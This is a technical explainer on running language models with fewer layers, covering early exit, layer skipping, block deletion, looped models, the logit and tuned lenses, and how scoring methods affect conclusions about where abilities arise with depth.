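# Language models cut short: how ability changes with depth and what this shows about where it arises

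## What it means to shorten a language model and measure what remains

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all current models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the text passes through a stack of similar processing steps called layers. A model's depth is its number of layers. Small open models often have around 30, and Meta's Llama-2-70B, released in 2023, has 80. In training and in ordinary use, every layer runs for every piece of text.

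One can run a trained model without all its layers by stopping the computation partway, leaving out a layer, or cutting a stretch of layers from the middle. A depth-truncated model is a trained model that runs with fewer layers, or fewer passes through a repeated block, than it had in training. Engineers truncate models because running fewer layers takes less computation. Researchers also do it to learn how a model works. If an ability survives the loss of some layers, they infer that those layers were not essential to it, but the basic structure of a transformer shows why this inference is not entirely safe.

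### From text to prediction

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to each token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Only attention moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes a weighted mix of material from that position and earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector there. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes attention mainly as routing and combining information, and MLPs as often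 retrieving facts. The readout follows the last layer and consists of a normalization step, which rescales the vector, and an output matrix, which turns the vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Write x(l) for the residual stream as it enters layer l, and f for everything the layer computes. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from this equation:

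x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Every layer has its own weights, so f differs from layer to layer. Applying the equation L times, with the layers numbered from 0, gives a sum:

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1))

The final vector is the embedding plus one contribution per layer. It looks as if one could strike out any term and lose only that term. A network of just two layers shows why this fails. Call the layers f₀ and f₁:

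x(2) = x(0) + f₀(x(0)) + f₁(x(0) + f₀(x(0)))

Without the lower layer, this becomes x(0) + f₁(x(0)). The contribution of f₀ is gone, and the contribution of f₁ changes too, because its input is now unlike those it received in training. In a deep model, the change carries through every layer above. Gromov and colleagues therefore predicted that a layer should be safe to remove if it changes the vector very little, and that removing a layer near the bottom should do more harm than removing one near the top, because more layers depend on the lower one.

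### Four ways to run fewer layers

Early exit stops the model after an intermediate layer and applies the readout to that layer's output. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, express the saving as a skip ratio, the share of layers that never run. Exiting a 32-layer model after layer 16 gives a ratio of 0.5. For a given text, the layers up to the exit compute exactly what they compute in the full model. But the readout was trained on vectors from layer 32, and here it receives vectors from layer 16. Any resulting error is called readout mismatch, so a poor score after an early exit may reflect this mismatch rather than a missing ability.

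Some systems choose the exit layer separately for each token. Later tokens attend to earlier ones at every layer, but a token that exited early has no state in the layers above its exit. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) explains that the system must then supply a substitute for the missing state.

Layer skipping bypasses one layer at run time, passing its input unchanged to the next layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used it in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* to trace how layers affect one another. All the weights stay in memory, so the experimenter can skip the layer for one prompt, or for only some of its tokens, and restore it afterwards. The layers above still run, but on altered input, and the readout still receives the output of the usual last layer.

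Block deletion permanently removes several consecutive layers, so the vector that used to enter the first deleted layer now enters the first layer after the gap. The layers before the gap work as they did, but the later ones receive unfamiliar input. Researchers therefore often follow deletion with healing, a modest amount of further training that adapts the model to the deletion.

A looped model consists of an input block, a shared block that runs k times in succession, and an output block (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, *One Model to Loop Them All*, 2026). Its effective depth is the number of input and output layers plus k times the number of shared layers. Ladhak and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model has 14 input, 24 shared and 14 output layers (counting attention and MLP layers separately), so it runs 52 layers at one loop and 124 at four. Going from four loops to one removes 72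 steps of computation without removing any weights. If an ability disappears, the cause is therefore the loss of repetition, not the loss of parameters that only later passes use. *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that performance also degrades when the number of loops at run time differs from the number in training, so Ladhak and colleagues train on a mixture of loop counts.

These differences make phrases such as "half the model" easy to misread. In a model with layers numbered 1 to 32, "the first 16 layers" means layers 1 to 16 followed by the readout. "The model with 16 layers deleted" could mean any of 17 models, depending on where the deleted block starts, and only one of them is the same as the early exit. Gromov and colleagues' simplest recipe deletes the deepest layers except the last, which here leaves layers 1 to 15 and layer 32. This model shares 15 of its 16 layers with the early-exit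 model, yet the two can behave quite differently because early exit always drops the last layer, which has an unusual role. Gromov and colleagues found that, in most of the models they measured, blocks that included the final layer changed the residual stream the most or nearly the most, and they concluded that one should never drop that layer.

### What the scores measure

A capability curve plots a model's score on a task against the number or fraction of layers kept. Its shape depends on both the model and the type of score, and studies in this area often use three types.

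Next-token loss is the most direct measure. The experimenter runs the model on ordinary text and averages the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of 1 gives zero, and a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens gives about 10.8. Gromov and colleagues divide the loss by the value for a uniform guess, which depends on vocabulary size, so that random guessing scores 1 for every model. The loss changes smoothly, reflecting small shifts in probability even when the top-ranked token stays the same.

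Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the right option gets the highest score. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge across many subjects, offers four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Llama-2-70B scores about 69%, and a fall to 25% would be a total loss even though a quarter of the answers would still be correct. A model can also score at chance by choosing the same option almost every time. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the readout at successive layers and found that the early layers of Llama3-8B favoured one option almost regardless of the question.

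Tests of generated answers require the model to write out its response. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Gromov and colleagues had the model write one solution per problem and checked its final answer against the correct one. Guessing would almost never succeed, and the model must produce a long series of tokens to reach an answer. If each token had a 99% chance of being acceptable and any error made the final answer wrong, a 100-token solution would succeed only 37% of the time. Real models can recover from errors, so this estimate is pessimistic, but it shows how damage that barely changes the loss could ruin a written answer.

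The choice between these scores can change the conclusion about depth. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two used the probabilities the model gave to ready-made answers or continuations, and by those measures removing the earliest layers did most of the damage. The third had the model generate its answer, and by that measure removing middle and deep layers also hurt substantially. A claim that the deep layers hold no knowledge is therefore incomplete without the scoring method.

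### A toy example

Suppose a question has two answers, and define the lead as the logit of the right one minus the logit of the wrong one. Because the output matrix is linear, each layer's addition to the residual stream changes the lead by a specific amount (ignoring normalization). Suppose the lead starts at −1 and three layers add 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Readout applied after | Layer adds | Lead | Top answer | Probability of right answer | Loss in nats |
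|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | −1.0 | wrong | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Layer 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | wrong | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Layer 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | wrong | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Layer 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | right | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Accuracy does not change over the first two layers and then jumps at layer 3, while loss improves with every layer. Both descriptions are correct. The third layer contributes hardly more than the second, and accuracy jumps there only because of the threshold at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and recommends using a continuous score before claiming a jump.

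A model may start to answer different benchmark questions correctly at different layers. If so, accuracy over the whole benchmark rises gradually with depth. It jumps only if the answers to many questions become correct at about the same depth.

The example proves that steady accumulation can produce a sudden correct answer, but there is evidence that real models sometimes work differently. Shi and colleagues tracked essentially the same quantity, the correct option's logit minus the highest logit among the other options, averaged over questions. In Llama3-8B it stayed negative through the early layers and then crossed zero abruptly at layer 18; in Qwen3-4B it crossed zero at layer 30. They describe a sharp transition rather than an even build-up. A scoring threshold cannot explain this result because the measure is continuous, but readout mismatch at the intermediate layers might explain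 part of it.

The debate about sudden gains during training has reached a similar conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that jumps on MMLU persisted when continuous scores replaced accuracy, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities but not all. Whether a smooth process underlies a given capability curve therefore has to be checked case by case.

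### Readable, needed and stored

When people ask at which layer a model "knows" something, they could mean three different things: at what depth an answer becomes readable, which layers the model needs to produce it, or where the weights store the underlying knowledge.

In the toy example, the right answer becomes readable after layer 3. To find which layers are needed, we can leave out each one in turn and assume, unrealistically, that the others still add the same amounts. Without layer 1, the right answer's lead ends at +0.1, so the model still gets it right. The lead ends at −0.2 without layer 2 and at −0.3 without layer 3, so the model gets it wrong in both cases. By this test, layers 2 and 3 are necessary and layer 1 is dispensable, although layer 1 also raised the lead. The test doesn't show where the information is stored. The 0.6 from layer 3 might come from a fact in that layer's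 own weights, or from attention copying something that layer 1 had written at another token.

The latter possibility is close to what happens in real models. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose correct completion is "Apple". In GPT-2 and GPT-J, early MLPs add many related attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation (here, ownership) then reaches the final position, and attention in the upper layers extracts the fitting attribute from the subject. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. An early exit below those layers would miss "Apple" at the final position, even though much of the relevant information was already present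 at the subject's last token. The attention heads that extract the attribute also hold some of the knowledge, since they often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights.

Tests of readability usually apply the readout to an intermediate layer, either directly (the logit lens) or after a trained correction (the tuned lens). Barez and colleagues stress that these tests show information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Later layers may not use that information at all.

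Removal tests intervene in the computation, but they can understate what a layer does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) knocked out attention layers and found that another attention layer increased its effect, while late MLPs that normally suppress the leading token suppressed it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A small drop after removal is therefore weak evidence that a layer was idle. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) add that the "true effect" of a fully compensated component is unclear. They also found that repair is imperfect across general text, so the most important components still tend to stand out. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that backup components become active in response to a removal. In the cases it examines, the opposing components already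 counteract the removed part in the intact model.

Storage is the hardest of the three to establish. One method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject, which ruins the prediction. For a prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then copies in vectors from a run without noise at a few neighbouring layers and records how much of the probability returns. If the layers that restore the answer also stored the fact, they should be the best place to rewrite it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised the figure to 94.8%. Finding the layers that carry a fact during a prediction can therefore be almost no help in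 choosing which weights to change.

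## Reading answers from intermediate layers

Researchers can apply the readout to every layer in a single run of the model to see at what depth an answer becomes readable. However, readout mismatch makes the predictions hard to interpret, and some findings about depth differ between the logit lens and the tuned lens.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using GPT-2. The final vector x(L) is the vector after l layers plus everything that the later layers add. With W for the output matrix and norm for the normalization step, the model's scores are therefore

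scores = W · norm( x(l) + f(x(l)) + … + f(x(L−1)) )

The logit lens drops the later terms:

logit lens(l) = W · norm( x(l) )

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens amounts to replacing the later layers' output with zero, a rather arbitrary value. If those layers add nearly the same vector for every text, the readout always received that vector in training, but the lens leaves it out. Representations also drift with depth, so a feature can lie along one direction at layer 10 and another at layer 30. The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several later models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token at more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

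The tuned lens corrects the vector before the readout receives it:

tuned lens(l) = W · norm( A(l) · x(l) + b(l) )

Here A(l) is a square matrix and b(l) a constant vector, and each layer has its own pair. To train them, the experimenter freezes the model, runs it on ordinary text and adjusts A and b until the lens's probabilities come as close as possible to the model's final ones. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

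KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the final layer's probability for token v, q(v) is the lens's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Belrose and colleagues started from a lens that changes nothing and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

KL divergence also shows how biased the logit lens can be. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability the lens gave each token over a large sample of text, then compared these averages with the final layer's. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one with 75 times as many parameters as the other, differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had far less bias.

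*One Size Does Not Fit All*, a study of early exit on small models, shows what each part of the correction contributes. It counts an early token as acceptable if the token is among the most probable ones that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. At layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B, the uncorrected readout produced an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time. Rotating the vector first raised this to between 5% and 10%, depending on the text. Adding a single scale factor raised it to between 35% and 47%, and using an unrestricted matrix with an offset raised it to between 61% and 78%. A small neural network with three times as many parameters added less than one percentage point. So a layer can have a logit lens score near zero even when a linear correction makes most of its tokens readable.

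The correction can also mislead, because a trained lens can add information that the layer doesn't have. Belrose and colleagues argue that their training method prevents this. They train the lens to match the model's own predictions rather than the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning what the model doesn't know. That argument covers only knowledge that the full model lacks. The final predictions also depend on the later layers, and training may build some of those layers' work into A and b. In the prompt about who owns Beats Music, attention in the upper layers retrieves "Apple". A lens at a lower layer might learn to give "Apple" a high score from a vector that encodes only the company and the question, and the answer would then seem to be present before the model had retrieved it. A lens trained on general text is unlikely to absorb many single facts this way, but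 it could absorb common associations.

Because of the offset b, the lens would show a sensible guess even if a layer held no information about the next token. The lens would still have to output some distribution, and the one with the lowest average KL divergence from the model's final predictions is the average of those predictions. Its top-ranked token would be something like "the" or a comma.

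Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens and the model rely on the same features. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output and removed them from the model's own vectors, which tended to change the model's output disproportionately too. This makes it unlikely that the lens mostly reads features the model does not use, but it does not show whether the model has finished computing an answer at that depth. A trained readout can also fail for reasons unrelated to the layer, such as its training text. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a readout trained only on English prose gave acceptable tokens 66% of the time on prose and 17% on Python code, while one trained on prose, code and a third kind of text reached 64% and 61% at the same layer.

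### Common words in the early layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. Each model's vocabulary was sorted by frequency, and the ten most common tokens account for about a quarter of the text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, these ten made up more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common ranked first in only about 10% of passages in the early layers and roughly 40% at the end.

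Most early predictions change by the final layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened to about 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most common tokens, and to nearly all of those outside the thousand most common. Some of the unchanged predictions must match by chance, since the same ten tokens make up about a third of Pythia's final predictions.

Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". In their reading, the model first guesses from word frequencies because it has little context available, and later layers replace the guess with a token that fits. Their numbers support this reading, but a tuned lens would produce the same numbers at a layer with nothing to decode. The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers, which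 is plausible given its record.

The tuned lens has been checked in two ways. In the first check, the lens gave common words about the same average probability as the final layer did. This match doesn't show that the layer contributes anything, because the training objective pushes the lens towards those averages either way. In the second, more informative check, the lens was retrained with the weight of the word "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction, so overweighting of that word in training can't fully explain how often the lens predicts it. Neither check shows that the later layers use the early guess. The cautious conclusion is that the first layers hold little information about which particular token comes next.

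### Multiple-choice answers and facts

For multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues could check the lens against an experiment that doesn't use one. They gave each model four worked examples followed by a question, and tracked the rank of every valid answer through the layers. On MMLU, the letters A, B, C and D usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network. In the second half they competed for the top rank, and in Pythia-6.9B the top-ranked letter kept changing. On SST, a test that asks whether a film review is positive or negative, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model first collects the valid answers and then chooses among them.

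The researchers checked the tuned lens results with activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. They took the vector at the answer position while the model was processing a film review and inserted it at the same layer during an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the patch was in the early layers, but beyond a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, this switch came near the layer where the valid options first filled the top ranks of the tuned lens output. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the transition too late because near misses, such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter, occupied some of the top ranks.

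Patching therefore gives good evidence for the first step. At some middle depth, the vector at the answer position fixes which set of labels the model will use, and the later layers no longer recover the right set from the rest of the prompt. The evidence for the second step is weaker, because a patched vector would lead to "positive" whether the model had already selected that label or had only narrowed the choice to two. The abrupt crossing that Shi and colleagues found in Llama3-8B is more direct evidence for the choice itself, although it also relies on reading intermediate layers.

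For factual questions from the MQuAKE dataset that the models answered correctly, Gupta and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens gave the model's eventual token the top rank. Single-token answers reached the top rank at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. When the answer had several tokens, the first reached it at about layer 25 in both models. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token reached it around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. In an answer such as "New York City", the later tokens are much easier to predict once the model has produced "New".

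Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a longer answer needs more layers because the model must also anticipate the rest of the answer. But when they repeated the analysis on factual errors, using Gemini 2.5 to mark where each wrong answer ended, long answers needed no more layers than short ones, so length alone does not explain the extra depth.

They report a similar contrast between kinds of words. In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reach it nearer layer 20. I trust this result least, because another study found nearly the reverse.

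*Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) measured the layer at which a token first matched the final output when Llama-2 chat models translated German into English. The average was 25.7 for determiners, 26.8 for punctuation and 19.8 for nouns. Shan and colleagues used a different task from Gupta and colleagues, and also a different tool. They used the model's own readout, while Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens. If a lens ranks "the" first by default, then whenever the answer is "the", that answer will seem to be settled from the earliest layers. Both studies found that the first piece of a longer unit needs more depth than the pieces after it. Shan and colleagues saw this within single words that the vocabulary splits into several tokens.

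### How many layers a model could skip

The right token is often readable before the final layer, and Shan and colleagues concluded roughly that the remaining layers are then unnecessary. They called early exit a natural capability because it needed no extra training. For every token that Llama-2-7b-chat produced, they found the earliest layer with the same top-ranked token as the final layer. On average this was layer 23.5 of 32 in translation and 20.6 on GSM8K, so an ideal exit rule would have skipped about a quarter of the layers in translation and a little over a third on GSM8K while producing identical text.

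Wei and colleagues reached a much gloomier result with newer models. Their early-exit adaptability score combines the skip ratio w with a similarity s, the cosine similarity between a layer's logits and the final logits, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score(l) = s^α · w^(1−α)

The weight α sets the balance between fidelity and savings, and the model's overall score is the average across all possible exit layers. Scores fall in a narrower range than the scale suggests. If the two factors count equally and the rescaling turns a cosine of −1 into 0 and leaves a cosine of 1 unchanged, a model whose every layer matched the last perfectly would score only about 0.67, because late exits save little. A model whose intermediate logits had zero similarity to the final ones would still score about 0.47.

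Wei and colleagues then ran an oracle test, in which the exit rule uses information no working system would have. For each new token, they ran the full model, computed the logits at every layer, and took the token from the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final ones. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points.

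| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% → 24% | 0% | 53% → 53% | 0% | 0.36 |
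| Qwen3-8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

In a 32-layer model, skipping 4.69% of layers means skipping 1.5 layers per token on average. Llama3-8B skips 0.18%, or about one layer every 17 tokens. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so one answer changes the accuracy by one percentage point. Qwen2-7B's 24% accuracy on MMLU is no better than guessing.

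The two studies' results differ even where their tests nearly overlap. On GSM8K, the ideal exit saved about 36% of the layers in the chat version of Llama-2-7B, while the oracle saved 2% in Llama-2-7B. Most of the gap probably comes from the exit rule. Wei and colleagues compare all the logits, including those for tens of thousands of tokens that the model would never choose. The top token can be correct long before the other logits stop changing, and it can still be wrong when the logits are similar overall. Exiting once the top token was correct would have saved more layers without reducing accuracy. Their table therefore gives an upper limit for one kind of rule, although they present it as a limit for early exit in general.

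The 2024 measurement errs in the other direction because it accepts the first layer that agrees with the final token, even if the next layer changes the prediction again. Checking for that agreement also requires running the whole model. Shan and colleagues tried three practical rules: exit when the top probability is high, when the distribution is concentrated on few tokens, or when several successive layers agree. Without extra training, these rules chose layers far from the ideal ones, and Llama-2 ran only slightly faster. The evidence suggests that the final token is often readable well before the last layer in these models, but that nothing simple in the intermediate predictions reliably shows when it is safe to stop.

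The evidence that newer models are less suited to early exit is also less clear than Wei and colleagues suggest. The score falls from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but in the Qwen family it rises with each generation, from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51. GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, has the highest score of all the models they tested.

They also looked for causes. Larger models usually scored higher within the Qwen3, Llama3 and Llama4 families, and the authors expect the most from models above 20 billion parameters. They also compared three architectures, using one model for each. Qwen3-8B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and its logits gradually approached the final ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and its logits aligned later. Mamba-Codestral-7B, which replaces attention with a state that it updates token by token,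 looked least suitable. One model per architecture is weak evidence, and GPT-OSS-20B is itself a mixture-of-experts model.

The evidence on training is more direct, because the architecture stays fixed. In Pythia-12B, similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly with depth early in training, but later checkpoints had a long stretch of low similarity in the middle layers. In Qwen3-4B, the instruction-tuned version aligned with its final output at a later layer than the base version did. Both results suggest that training shifts decisive computation towards the end of the network, or at least makes the intermediate layers harder to decode with the final readout. Logits alone are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

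### Depth and the kind of text

Wei and colleagues found that the workload mattered little. Qwen3-8B's similarity curves had much the same shape on MMLU, GSM8K, a set of graduate-level science questions and a set of programming problems. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, from September 2026, reports large differences. It attached a trained readout halfway up three models and let a token exit if the readout's top probability exceeded a threshold. For each kind of text, the threshold was the lowest at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable to the full model, in the sense described above. These are the shares of tokens that could exit:

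| Kind of text | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 67% | 73% | 90% |
| Customer-service replies | 57% | 63% | 72% |
| Python functions | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Explanations in English | 22% | 9% | 24% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 8% | 10% | 15% |

The Chinese prompts covered the same topics as the English ones, so language seems to affect the results in two of the models, although no native speaker checked the translation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the results for the two languages hardly differ.

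These results are compatible with the earlier ones. An average similarity over all logits measures how far a typical vector is from its final state. An exit rate counts how many tokens are predictable enough to pass a test, and formulaic writing contains many more of those. A model can therefore have a fairly stable pattern of processing across depth while the share of easy tokens varies widely with the text. The studies also used different readouts and texts. Wei and colleagues applied the model's own readout without correction, and their four workloads consisted of exam questions and code, with no equivalent of the customer-service replies or the Chinese explanations.

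The first row does not show that arithmetic needs only half the network. All three models solved all 60 test problems when they ran in full. With early exit at half depth and a threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. Raising the threshold to 0.85 gave 11, 34 and 40. Both thresholds are stricter than those used for the 96% to 98% in the table. One problem asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. The full model answered 15 miles per gallon, while the early-exit system wrote a plausible introduction, gave the figure 1,000 with no basis and then began to repeat itself.

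A response of this kind has about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five carry the answer. The other 195 are easy to predict and dominate the average. The lost answers show that token-by-token agreement with the full model can be high when the ability has mostly gone. They do not measure the middle layer's ability in isolation, because the early-exit system also had to fill in missing attention states for the layers it skipped, and each bad token became part of the context for the next one.

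### When an earlier layer beats the last

Intermediate layers sometimes give better answers than the final layer, which has served as the standard so far. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models classification tasks with worked examples whose labels were consistently wrong, for instance with "positive" and "negative" swapped. They applied the logit lens at each layer of 11 models, most small by present standards, and compared the results with those for correctly labeled examples.

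In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false examples. It diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, after which it kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this point lay between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. Over 14 datasets, the full GPT-J scored 37.4% after false examples, and 47.7% when they set everything after layer 16 to zero. With correct examples, the same change lowered accuracy only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. The gain with false examples was much smaller in two other models, at under three points for GPT2-XL and less than one for GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error.

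They traced most of the effect in GPT-J to attention. Removing only the late attention heads gave 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late MLPs gave 38.0%. Some of these heads look back at earlier examples of the same class and copy their false labels. The late layers are therefore competently following the pattern in the prompt, which counts as a failure only because the experimenters score against the true labels. Stopping early keeps an answer that depends less on the examples.

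Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, turned this observation into a safeguard. Their system exits at the first layer whose confidence passes a threshold. If no layer passes, it discards the supplied context and answers from the question alone. To set the threshold, they define a loss for each question:

loss = error with context and early exit − error of the full model without context

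A positive value means that the context did harm. Wynn and colleagues use a calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit, with a statistical guarantee for new questions of the same kind. The guarantee held in tests on eight classification tasks with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and two versions trained for early exit, and on a reading-comprehension task with the older T5-Large. It applies only to the average loss, so the loss on a particular prompt can still exceed the limit. They also had to forbid exits in the first half of the network, because early layers were often highly confident in wrong answers. High confidence at an intermediate layer therefore may not be a sign of knowledge.

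Intermediate layers can also be better than the last one for purposes other than predicting the next token. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers as sources of embeddings, vectors that represent a text for uses such as search or classification. On 32 text-embedding tasks, intermediate layers consistently gave stronger features than the last one. These tasks use the vector directly, without the model's readout, so a layer can hold a lot of information about a text even when its next-token predictions are useless. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would answer better if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A plausible reason the final layer does worse is that its vector has to serve the next prediction, and details that don't help with that may fade.

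### Counting a question as solved if any layer gets it right

The gains in GPT-J came from a single cut-off for all questions, and the safeguard against bad context picks its exit without seeing the correct answer. Gains are much larger when researchers search the layers separately for each question to find one that happens to be right. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RAEE* for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels. They report that intermediate layers could correct 90.66% of the final layer's errors on average, provided that the model exited at the proper layer.

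Guessing alone can produce a figure like this. If a question has c options and k layers guess independently, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − 1/c)^k

| Independent guesses | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 44% |
| 4 | 94% | 68% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so 24 layers amount to far fewer than 24 independent guesses. But when a question has two options, between three and four independent random guesses are enough to include the right answer 90.66% of the time.

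Fixed guesses, like random ones, can inflate the any-layer score. If one layer always favours "positive" and another always favours "negative", then for every review one of them is right, and the any-layer score is 100% even though neither uses the text. Llama3-8B, whose early layers have a fixed preference, and Pythia-6.9B, whose preference changes across layers, come close to this.

The results of Huang and colleagues illustrate the inflation. On SST-2, the full model scored 83.6%, and correcting 90.66% of its errors would raise this to about 98.5%. When their method had to choose the exit layer without access to the answer, it scored 84.6%. It gained far more on some other tasks, for instance rising from 51% to 84% in telling subjective sentences from objective ones. There, however, the method chooses a layer by finding similar training sentences and the layers at which the model classified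 them correctly. If some layers tend to predict "subjective" and others "objective", the choice of layer can pass on the labels of the training sentences, so the gain need not reflect knowledge in the intermediate layers.

A milder form of the error is to test every layer on the same questions and report the best score. On 100 four-option questions, 32 layers that guessed independently would average 25%, but the best would typically score about 34%. To avoid this, an experimenter can choose the layer on one set of questions and score it on another. Repeating the whole procedure with a shuffled answer key shows how high a score the search can produce by chance.

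## Deleting blocks of layers and measuring question answering

Deleting a block of layers from further down a model keeps the last layers, which an early exit always removes, and gives very different results. In March 2024, two research groups separately reported that Llama 2 models could lose between a quarter and a half of their layers and still answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Both groups took this as a sign that many of the deeper layers were redundant. Later experiments largely reproduced the measurements but weakened that conclusion.

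### Choosing, deleting and healing a block

To find a block that would be safe to delete, Gromov and colleagues measured how closely its output resembles its input, using the angle between the two vectors. For a block of n layers that starts at layer l, the angular distance is

d(l, n) = (1/π) · arccos( x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) )

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.14. The researchers measured this distance at the last token of each text, the only position that can draw on the whole text, and averaged it over 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages.

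To remove n layers, they computed the angular distance for every possible starting layer and deleted the block with the smallest distance. In an 80-layer model, a 40-layer block can start at 41 places. Running the intact model gives the distances needed to rank all 41 blocks, without testing 41 shortened models. The blocks with the smallest distances were usually among the deeper layers.

To heal the shortened model, they trained it on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4. They froze the original weights and trained only small matrices added to the MLPs, which let each experiment run on a single GPU.

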